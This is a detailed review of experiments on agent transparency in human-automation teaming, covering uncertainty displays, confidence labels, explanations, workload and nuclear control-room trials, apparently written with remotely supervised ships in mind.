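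The later journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), reports in its abstract better performance and trust calibration with greater transparency, along with longer response times and no significant increase in workload. The abstract describes the three displays as basic information, basic information with reasoning, and basic information with reasoning and uncertainty, which differs from earlier accounts of the follow-up. It gives no separate test of uncertainty. The evidence therefore supports the combination of predictions, faded vehicles, hollow circles and text. Showing uncertainty may have a separate benefit, but this is unproven.

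Participants' opinions were more mixed than their performance. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) found in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. In the follow-up, participants most trusted the agent's ability to analyse information when they could see its uncertainty, but most trusted its suggestions when they could not. This could be sensible, because an agent that identifies a gap in its knowledge may seem a better analyst while its recommendation looks less safe.

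Research outside IMPACT gives some support for showing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, in which colours and symbols marked the limits of uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading. These markings helped people more than the software's probability estimate did, whether or not the logic behind the estimate was shown. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

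The 2018 review also cites a study by Helldin and others of an automated system that classified targets. People classified more targets correctly when they could see the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty in the data, but they took longer and had a higher workload. IMPACT participants also took longer, but their workload did not increase. They had two minutes for each planning trial, which is enough to read an explanation, but an operator who has to respond to a ship close ahead may not have that long.

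### Following a robot with a squad

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. It chose its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle, and a soldier monitored it on a small display. Soldiers may come under fire at any time, so the designers wanted the display to be readable at a glance.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three versions of a robot's interface on 45 students, 15 per group. The basic version showed the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red. The second version added map zones for enemy or friendly fire, good or bad communications, and easy or difficult terrain, with hazards in red and helpful zones in green. The third version added a second set of icons for the robot's predicted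 condition and made uncertain zones semi-opaque.

Participants watched six scenarios and answered questions such as which resource the robot had last lost. They rated their trust in the system before and after the scenarios on a scale from 11 to 77.

| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
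| Average trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 66 | 78 | 70 |
| People who named the status icons as useful | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| People who named the zones as useful | Not shown | 11 | 3 |

Trust rose only in the middle group. The change in trust differed significantly between the groups overall (p = .045), but no two groups differed significantly, and there was no effect on another trust questionnaire. The group with the fullest display began with the highest trust and ended only 0.6 points below the middle group. These results are weak evidence that showing uncertainty damaged trust, especially since the group that saw uncertainty also saw predictions.

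Later and shorter accounts make the result sound clearer. Cha and colleagues write that the middle group trusted the robot more than the other two groups did. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), which appears to describe the same experiment or a very similar one, concludes that people who received more transparency information reported higher trust. Boyce and colleagues' figures fit that conclusion when reasons were added to status information, but not when predictions and uncertainty were added too.

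The extra information did not improve situation awareness either. The two groups with zones did about equally well on the six questions used to compare them (p = .98). When asked which parts of the display had been useful, nobody with the fullest version named the uncertain zones or the predicted-status icons. Most named the current-status icons, as did people with the basic version. Boyce and colleagues thought the study was too small and best treated as a pilot.

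A second experiment separated predictions from uncertainty, as the IMPACT follow-up had done. Each participant used four displays: one with level 1, one with levels 1 and 2, one with all three levels, and one with all three levels and uncertainty. Participants also had to watch the simulated surroundings for threats.

The designers replaced the rows of status icons with a small panel that showed the robot's goal, its main reason and its predicted losses. Squares beside a symbol showed how much of a resource the robot would use. For example, one solid square and one semi-opaque square beside a battery symbol meant the robot would certainly lose one level of charge and might lose a second. On the map, semi-opaque rings surrounded events whose effects were uncertain.

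Participants understood the robot's reasons better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. With all three levels, they also predicted its future state better than with either simpler display, and they trusted the robot most. The effects were modest, with eta squared of about .06 for situation awareness and .10 for trust. Workload did not differ between the displays.

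When the display also showed uncertainty, participants did not have significantly higher situation awareness or trust than they had with the simpler displays. Cha and colleagues describe this as a loss of the earlier gains and advise designers to be careful when showing uncertainty.

However, losing a significant advantage is different from a significant decline. For example, if three displays have average trust scores of 60, 65 and 63, and only differences of four points or more are significant, the second display scores significantly higher than the first and the third does not, but the second and third do not differ significantly. The trust results followed this pattern. The 2018 review reports that trust fell slightly, but not significantly, after the researchers added uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* states more cautiously that trust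 did not increase further. The experiment shows no benefit from displaying uncertainty in this task, but it does not establish that doing so was harmful.

### Explanations for the lost gains

Cha and colleagues suggest that seeing the uncertainty may have helped people calibrate their trust. If a robot's prediction of its power use is uncertain, an operator who sees this should perhaps trust the prediction less, in which case a fall in trust would be an improvement.

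But trust ratings alone cannot show calibration, and participants in the second robot study monitored the robot without accepting or refusing its advice. Calibration also does not explain why the gains in situation awareness disappeared, because someone who trusts a robot less should still be able to report what it is doing and why. The IMPACT follow-up is better evidence of calibration because participants accepted more good plans and refused more bad ones, although predictions may have caused the improvement.

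A third robot study, still in progress when Cha and colleagues described it, was better suited to testing calibration because the robot sometimes made mistakes, so researchers could compare people's trust with the robot's reliability. For example, when the squad got down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot might mistake this for a response to enemy fire.

Clutter is another possible explanation. Extra marks take time to read, and participants who were also watching for threats may have had little time to spare. This explanation fits the longer response times in the IMPACT follow-up, and it fits the fact that no one in the first robot study named the uncertain zones as useful. Participants did not report a higher workload, but any who ignored the marks would have had no extra work to report. Pooled results from many studies are a better basis for judging workload than these experiments alone.

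Some evidence suggests that extra information does not always hurt performance by cluttering the display. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others with a scheduling aid that used green, yellow or red to show how reliable its information was on factors such as travel time and weather. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among people who saw these ratings than among people who didn't. Information about uncertainty can therefore help busy people if they can read it quickly and see how it affects the decision.

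The uncertainty signs may also have been ambiguous. A solid square beside the battery shows one predicted outcome, while a solid square followed by a faint one shows two possible outcomes. With the second display, a question about how much charge the robot will have left is harder to answer, even for someone who understands the situation perfectly. The questions could therefore partly explain why situation awareness scores did not show the expected gain.

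Colour and opacity could also conflict. In the first robot study, a yellow background on a predicted-status icon meant the robot might lose some of a resource, and a red background meant it would lose a lot. A semi-opaque background meant the loss might be small or might not happen. A semi-opaque red icon therefore meant both that the robot would lose a lot and that it might lose little or nothing. The icon's apparent colour would also depend on what lay behind it, as with any faded icon.

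Research with another agent, RoboLeader, supports the idea that ambiguous information can undo the benefit of an explanation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people who guided a convoy while RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both along with the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

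In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not the alternative. Those given a reason chose better routes and were less inclined to accept recommendations complacently. Participants who were also told the age of the information did about as badly as those given no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or thickened. The two groups that did worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader.

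In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons now helped little, and they seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. People who can already compare the routes may need the agent's explanation less.

Chen and colleagues had warned of a related problem with an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about how much to trust an agent. Operators would have to learn many combinations of colours and positions, and some with different meanings might be distinguished only by a small detail.

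Uncertainty information may have seemed more useful in IMPACT than in the robot studies because it was less ambiguous. IMPACT used yellow text to state what the agent did not know and what it had assumed, whereas the faint squares and rings in the robot studies left operators to work out the reason for the uncertainty. But IMPACT participants were also choosing between plans, while participants in the robot studies were following a robot and watching for threats, so the difference in task could also explain the result.

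### The signs that changed together

No experiment compared opacity with another way of showing the same uncertainty.

| Experiment | What the researchers added in the fullest display |
|---|---|
| First IMPACT experiment | Translucent vehicles and predictions |
| IMPACT follow-up | Faded vehicles, hollow circles and explanatory text |
| First robot study | Semi-opaque zones and icon backgrounds, and predictions |
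| Second robot study | Semi-opaque squares and rings |

The second robot study comes closest to testing opacity, because all its signs of uncertainty depended on it. But the comparison display showed no uncertainty, so any confusion could have come from the faintness of the squares or from the information that a loss was only possible. A better test would show the same uncertain battery loss as a faint square, as the range "1–2" and as a short sentence, while keeping everything else the same.

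The tested displays made uncertain vehicles and zones fainter, and it is also unclear whether this was the right choice. In 2014, Chen and colleagues listed the opposite, greater opacity, as a sign of uncertainty, citing MacEachren's experiments, in which people preferred uncertain symbols to look more obscured. People may still have understood the displays after training.

The participants in the IMPACT and robot studies were university students. Cha and colleagues explain that the researchers simplified the displays because the participants lacked experience. In the first robot study, about 45 minutes of training covered all the colours, icons and zones. This was very different from the special training in uncertainty that Chen and colleagues had recommended. Trained operators might read the same signs faster and more accurately, or might learn to ignore them if they rarely affected a decision.

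The IMPACT agent was wrong in three of every eight missions, which gave participants a strong reason to check its assumptions. An operator whose agent is wrong once in several hundred decisions has much less reason to keep reading the yellow text. Its errors also came from information that participants had in front of them. At sea, neither the agent nor the operator may know that a contact has changed course, and stating the agent's assumption clearly would help only if the operator could check it.

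## Experiments on stating an agent's confidence in its advice

The displays in IMPACT and the robot studies mostly showed uncertainty about the surroundings. A display can also state the agent's confidence in its advice. A confidence label takes up less of the screen than an explanation, and an operator could use it to decide which advice to check. A group at the University of Western Australia tested this idea in one of its experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles.

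### Choosing between two vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each. In each mission, the participant had 25 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles for reaching a search area. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Percentages showed how much each factor mattered, for example 80% for travel time and 10% for each of the others. Map symbols marked conditions such as rain, and those conditions changed a vehicle's figures only if they lay on its route.

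An agent called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as plan A and was right in 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a relevant condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both. After each mission, participants learned whether the agent had been right and whether they had.

Each participant completed half the missions with low transparency and half with high transparency. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the agent weighted each factor. The high-transparency display added bar charts of the agent's calculations, with a symbol for each condition it had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the chart had no rain symbol, the participant could see that the agent had missed the rain.

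Beside each recommendation, 67 participants saw a label describing the agent as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned in training that these meant 60% and 90%. The other 64 saw no labels.

| Average result | Low transparency, no labels | Low transparency, labels | High transparency, no labels | High transparency, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
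| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 1.83 | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a score of zero means they cannot tell at all. High transparency significantly improved every measure in the table except the correct rejection rate. It also raised trust and usability ratings. The labels had no significant overall effect on any measure.

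Participants had not ignored the labels, however. They agreed more readily, decided faster and reported less workload when the agent was highly confident.

| Average result for participants with labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
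| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All these differences were significant except the one in sensitivity. The researchers had expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to study the bar charts when a mistake was most likely, which would have made labels more useful with high transparency. They found no such effect on accuracy.

### Why following the labels did not help

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell right advice from wrong and how willing the operator is to agree. Suppose an operator gives each recommendation a mental score for how good it looks. Wrong advice scores 0 on average and right advice 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the gap between the averages in standard deviations, so here it is 2, close to the figures in the experiment. The operator accepts any recommendation that scores above a threshold.

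If the agent gives 100 recommendations and 75 are right, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 of 75 (98%) | 12.5 of 25 (50%) | 85.8 |
| 0.5 | 70.0 of 75 (93%) | 17.3 of 25 (69%) | 87.3 |
| 1 | 63.1 of 75 (84%) | 21.0 of 25 (84%) | 84.1 |

Sensitivity is 2 in every row. A higher threshold catches more wrong advice but also throws out more right advice.

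Suppose the operator uses a threshold of 0.5 without labels, but 1 for "somewhat confident" advice and 0 for "highly confident" advice. Whether this yields more than 87.3 correct decisions depends on how well the labels predict errors.

| Labels | "Somewhat confident" advice | "Highly confident" advice | Correct decisions with shifting threshold | Correct decisions from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
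| Unrelated to errors | 37.5 right, 12.5 wrong | 37.5 right, 12.5 wrong | 85.0 | 50 |
| As in the experiment | 30 right, 20 wrong | 45 right, 5 wrong | 88.5 | 65 |
| Sharper labels (invented) | 5 right, 20 wrong | 70 right, 5 wrong | 91.9 | 90 |

The last column is for an operator who accepts all "highly confident" advice and refuses the rest without looking further.

The experiment's labels reflected how reliable the advice was, with 60% of the "somewhat confident" advice and 90% of the "highly confident" advice being right. In each 100 missions, the "somewhat confident" label appeared on 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations but also on 30 correct ones, so advice with that label was still more likely to be right than wrong. An operator who rejected all of it would make 65 correct decisions, compared with 75 for an operator who accepted every recommendation.

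Even with the best possible thresholds, the labels would therefore give an operator with a sensitivity of 2 only about 1.5 more correct decisions per 100, a gain the experiment could easily have missed. Overall sensitivity was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without, and the spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.3 for the difference. That interval includes the increase of about 0.17 that the experiment's labels produce in the worked example. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from these labels but much weaker evidence about sharper ones.

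A low-confidence label would raise accuracy substantially only if it marked wrong advice without also marking much of the right advice. The sharper labels in the table mark the same 20 errors as those in the experiment, but only 5 correct recommendations instead of 30. The labels must also mark errors that the operator would otherwise miss, because even an accurate label would add little if it marked only obvious mistakes.

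*AI-supported clinical decision-making* describes a computer simulation of physicians aided by an AI whose confidence was strong when it was right and weak when it was wrong. Real software's confidence seldom matches its accuracy this reliably, but under this assumption, joint decisions generally improved even when the AI had low to moderate competence.

### Pilots and icing

Confidence information did help in an earlier flight-simulator experiment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the software's overall reliability, while the other half had a continually updated display of its confidence.

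Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the software's accuracy more precisely.

The labels in this experiment distinguished right advice from wrong much more clearly. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the icing software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some pilots reported doing so. This strategy fails when low-confidence advice is right, but it helps on average because three-quarters of that advice is wrong. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have lowered accuracy.

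Differences between the tasks may also have affected the results. The pilots judged the advice while flying an aircraft, whereas the students had one decision to make and all the information they needed to check the advice. A pilot could also see the software's confidence change and revise an earlier action, while a student's choice ended the mission. Because of all these differences, the experiments cannot show how much of the disagreement came from the sharper labels.

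Other experiments give some support to the idea that stating confidence helps more when people are busy. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms that distinguished a possible problem from a likely one had benefits over alarms that were only on or off. Their participants had a second task to do at the same time. Bartlett and McCarley asked people only to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from showing an automated aid's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

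Confidence information also failed to help in a simple ship task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants used a decision aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid gave the wrong direction in 4 of 32 manoeuvres. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence, which reflected the difficulty of each encounter. Seeing it improved neither their use of the advice nor the safety of their manoeuvres. Participants could already see both ships' courses, so the confidence figure may have added little to what they knew about the difficulty.

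People followed the aid less often in difficult encounters, where it made more mistakes. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might need more help with hard problems. Relying less on the aid could harm performance when it is less reliable than usual but still better than the person using it.

### Looking up from another task

Knowing how confident an agent is can also help an operator decide when to watch it. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while participants searched for targets on a tablet. Fog, which makes a car's sensors less reliable, came and went. For half the participants, the dashboard showed a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell.

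At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and signalled the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision. Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely. At the most dangerous moment they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They had also correctly answered more questions about the traffic in an earlier test. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from already understanding the traffic situation when the signal came.

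In the 40 seconds before the request, drivers with the display looked at the road more and at the tablet less than drivers without it. Trust in the car fell as the fog thickened among drivers with the display, but did not change with visibility among the others. The display gave drivers a reason to look up and see the fog, which both groups could have done.

However, drivers with the display reported more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear conditions, partly because they kept checking the heartbeat. They spent about 12% of their time looking at it shortly before the request. Kunze and colleagues suggest a display that people can notice without looking directly at it.

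This experiment tests confidence labels only indirectly. The heart rate followed the fog, so it showed environmental uncertainty, and the drivers received no recommendations to accept or refuse. Each driver also experienced only one failure, when the heart rate was at its highest. The result might be less favourable if the car failed in clear weather while the heartbeat was slow.

The task resembles the work of an operator ashore who handles one ship while software steers several others. A signal that a ship needs watching may help the operator, even if a confidence label adds little to advice they are already examining.

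### Agreement with wrong advice

Explanations improved decisions more than labels did in the vehicle experiment, but they did not help participants reject more wrong advice. The hit rate rose from about 86% to 91%, while the correct rejection rate stayed near 73%. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier experiment by the same group, found a similar pattern. The hit rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, and the correct rejection rate did not differ significantly. High transparency mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice when the agent was less reliable.

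The group describes this pattern as a bias towards agreeing with the agent, but the pattern can arise without people becoming less careful. In the worked example, suppose an explanation raises the average score of right advice from 2 to 2.5 and leaves wrong advice at 0. With the threshold still at 0.5, the operator accepts 98% of right advice instead of 93% and refuses the same 69% of wrong advice. The standard measure of bias compares the threshold with the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint has moved up, so the measure shows a stronger bias towards agreement even though the operator treats wrong advice as before.

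Leaning towards agreement is also sensible when advice is usually right. With an agent that is right 75% of the time, and if accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally serious mistakes, the participants in the 2024 experiment would have made more correct decisions by agreeing somewhat more often. The two mistakes are rarely equally serious at sea, where the danger of accepting a bad manoeuvre may justify a higher threshold for agreeing.

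A 2021 vehicle-management experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues had a more worrying result. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency lowered the correct rejection rate and also reduced sensitivity, meaning people became worse at telling good advice from bad. A shift in willingness to agree cannot explain that loss of sensitivity. An explanation may have this effect if it makes a plan look well reasoned without helping people find the plan's mistakes.

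Wrong advice can do harm even when no explanation comes with it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance fell steeply across several face-matching experiments whenever the AI's prediction was wrong. The paper suggests that people might rely on the AI less if they made their own judgement before seeing its prediction, but the evidence for this is preliminary. Making a judgement first would also take time that an operator may not have in a close encounter.

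The form of the advice may matter too. In an earlier icing study, Sarter and a colleague found that pilots did worse with inaccurate information than with no aid. The harm was greatest when the display gave instructions instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

### Finding a hostile ship

Explanations made no measurable difference to decisions in a task where evidence built up over many steps. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, showed participants a simple radar picture with their own ship and six others. One ship either gradually closed in on theirs or copied its movements. Participants moved their ship up to 35 times, watched how the others responded, and then named the hostile ship and its behaviour. All the ships sometimes moved at random, which hid the pattern.

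From the sixth move, software highlighted the ship it considered most likely to be hostile, and was right 87% of the time on average. Half of the 126 people in the analysis also saw a reason, such as a statement that ship 2 had copied their ship in 13 of the last 15 moves.

The highlighting improved accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75%, but the reasons did not significantly improve it further. When the software was wrong, people agreed with it 74% of the time if they saw a reason and 68% if they did not, which was not a significant difference (p = .39). Trust was higher with reasons, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0, but the extra trust did not improve performance.

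Participants seem to have read the reasons, because they paused longer when the first one appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the movements of six ships left them little capacity to use the information. The reasons may also have been redundant, because once people had found the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without a reason.

The radar picture changed often, but the ships moved only when the participant did. The experiment therefore tested heavy memory load more than time pressure. A display of each ship's recent track, which the researchers did not test, might relieve that load better than a sentence about one ship, because the operator could compare all six.

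### Information without a recommendation

If people agree too readily with advice, a designer could show the agent's calculations and leave out the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students doing the vehicle-choice task. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the agent's final figures for each vehicle, and a third also saw how it had calculated them. The recommendations were right in 82.5% of missions.

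Participants chose the better vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. They also made correct decisions an average of 1.3 seconds faster with recommendations. Participants who had extra information were slightly better at judging whether it was accurate without a recommendation (94%) than with one (93%). They may have examined the information more carefully without a recommendation, but this small improvement did not make up for losing the advice.

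Extra information significantly improved choices only when participants also had recommendations, but the size of the benefit did not differ significantly with and without them. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that explanations need recommendations, and no support for removing recommendations.

Participants with the fullest display, which showed the calculations, made correct decisions faster than those who saw only the final figures (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9) and had a lower workload. Checking a final figure meant repeating the calculation, whereas participants who could see the condition symbols could compare them with the map and spot a missing one. Participants with no extra information were fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

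### Letting operators choose how much to see

Another way to limit clutter is to show a simple display and let operators ask for more. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared this with fixed low and high transparency in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The agent was right in 80% of missions.

Participants asked for the fuller display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although they did not have to wait for it and it added little clutter. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked for it. In the first experiment, people chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

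Having the choice did not make participants better at telling right advice from wrong. Their workload was higher in the first experiment, possibly because choosing a display took some effort, but not in the second.

Fixed high transparency also did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either experiment, although it had in the group's earlier work. In the first experiment, participants switched between low and high transparency from mission to mission, which may have made it harder to learn to use the charts. In the second, each display had its own block of missions, and the advantage of high transparency appeared only in comparisons of the last block.

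The researchers pooled six of their vehicle-choice experiments. On average, high transparency raised hit rates and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload, though it did not improve correct rejection rates. The pooled results are stronger evidence than any one experiment, but they come from one research group that used closely related versions of one task and tested students who were still improving with practice.

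Operators who choose what to see can miss an agent's mistake when its advice looks routine, because they have no reason to open an explanation for a mission that seems easy. The researchers suggest giving operators an estimate of each mission's difficulty to help them choose. A display could also open the explanation automatically when independent data conflict with the agent's calculation, for example when weather radar shows rain on a route that the agent has treated as dry.

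## Reviews and control-room trials: does more information overload the operator?

Most of the experiments so far tested one display on one group of students, and their results for workload and situation awareness conflict. Reviews combine many such experiments, and a few trials have tested professional operators in more demanding simulations. People given more information about an agent usually don't report a higher workload, but some monitor the rest of the system less well.

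### What seventeen studies found

For *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments that compared displays with more and less information about how automation works. The experiments had to concern safety-critical work and measure situation awareness, workload or performance. The search returned 1,714 records, including 139 duplicates. They screened the rest by title and abstract, read 59 papers in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014.

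| Effect of more transparency | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (9 studies) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Workload | 4 | Most of the others | 2 |

A study counts as "better" here if any of its experiments or measures showed a gain. Workload rose in two studies. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they gave higher scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, mainly for physical demand, perhaps because they had more text to read. With more transparency, people responded faster in several studies and slower in one.

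These counts give a study of 10 people the same weight as a study of 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate average effects because many papers reported too few statistics. Twelve of the 17 studies had participants who were not experts in the work. Eight based their displays on the SAT model, including IMPACT and squad-robot experiments, so the review does not independently confirm those results.

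The benefits were clearest when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised automation they could take over. Results showed no clear pattern when people only watched, as an operator on standby ashore may do for hours. Only five of the studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. The others could easily have missed a trade-off, such as better awareness but a higher workload.

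### Two meta-analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of effects from many experiments. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) published one on this subject, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Short (2026) reports its average effects in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*:

| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine tasks | Tasks where the automation fails |
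|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Effect sizes like these are usually differences measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. People made far fewer errors with more transparency, but when the automation failed, the improvement was less than half as large and the increase in dependence was about four times as large.

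The evidence also looks thin on failures, which are the main reason for having a supervisor. If the overall effect on errors is a weighted average of the effects for routine tasks and for failures, routine tasks get about 95% of the weight.

The large effect on trust may also matter less when operators are busy. Short cites a study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted dependence less well when workload was high.

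Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, using stricter rules for which experiments could be compared. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance, but few of these were comparable because they disclosed such different kinds of information. One analysis combined ten studies that added a single type of information to a display, but it could not establish that transparency improves performance on average (Rajabiyazdi, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*).

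Ten varied studies can leave a wide margin of error, so this result does not rule out an effect of transparency. But it does make the large average reduction in errors a poor guide to the effect of any particular display. Suppose the average benefit is 0.3 standard deviations and the true effect varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 95% of displays would then have effects between −0.5 and 1.1, and nearly a quarter would make performance worse.

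Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results for workload or situation awareness, or checked whether journals had favoured positive findings. The sceptical case therefore rests on performance results, which provide little evidence about overload.

Even a reliable gain in situation awareness would be only partial evidence that operators perform better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. A display can help operators answer questions about an agent without much improving their decisions.

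### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. These experiments are among the most realistic tests of transparency.

The first two experiments studied automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as a controller that regulates a valve or an interlock that prevents an unsafe action. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it affected. Crews also had separate displays for checking controllers and programs in detail, and in the second experiment they received spoken information about what the automation was doing.

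In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Without the transparent displays, crews had to infer its progress from plant readings such as temperatures and pressures. The transparent displays added two screens that showed the agent's current step, its past, current and planned actions, and any alerts.

The abstract says that the third experiment failed to reproduce the earlier benefits. The fuller account by van de Merwe and colleagues shows that some results were worse:

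| Effect of more transparency | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Agent running the plant (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Achievement of goals | Better | No difference |
| Detection of abnormal plant conditions | Better | Worse |
| Checking of plant information | Better | Less checking |

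Crews who could see more of what the agent was doing noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention. Alternatively, seeing the agent's steps in order on a screen may have reassured crews that they had less need to check the plant themselves.

The experiments do not show that agent transparency is harmful in general, because the type of automation, the crew's task and the placement of the information all changed between the second experiment and the third. A fairer test would compare two displays for the same agent, one that draws its actions beside the affected equipment and one that shows them on a separate screen.

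For a ship, it is probably safer to draw the agent's intended track and the contact it is avoiding on the chart the operator already watches than to list the agent's actions in a separate panel, which would compete with the chart for attention. The second nuclear experiment also gives some support for showing reasons. Crews reported better situation awareness when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when the messages only described what had happened.

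### What an unchanged workload score can hide

The crews in the third experiment reported the same workload with and without the agent displays, but they missed more problems when they had the displays. Workload ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

Workload questionnaires can obscure short periods of high demand because people often complete them only once, after a long block of work. Suppose an operator's workload is 40 out of 100 for 38 minutes and 90 for the two minutes in which two ships need attention. The average is 42.5, only 2.5 points higher than if there had been no emergency. People don't calculate averages when they fill in a questionnaire, but a single score cannot show when the demand occurred. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment on letting people choose how much to see by asking for a rating after every mission.

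Small experiments may also miss a large increase in workload, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. Suppose each participant uses both displays, and the changes in workload score between displays have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 10 participants, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true average increase of about 15 points. With 176, it would have the same chance of detecting an increase of about 3 points.

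Participants can also keep their workload steady by working more slowly. People in the IMPACT follow-up took longer with the fullest display but did not report a higher workload. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* tested time pressure using the same kind of vehicle-choice task as Tatasciore and colleagues. When participants had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, their accuracy fell and their workload rose. High transparency still improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure.

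Operators can also avoid extra work by checking the automation less often. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency reduced how often people checked the automation without changing accuracy or workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a similar result among airline pilots who evaluated an agent's suggestions for diverting aircraft. Less checking is efficient if the display already shows the answer, but dangerous if the display repeats the agent's mistake.

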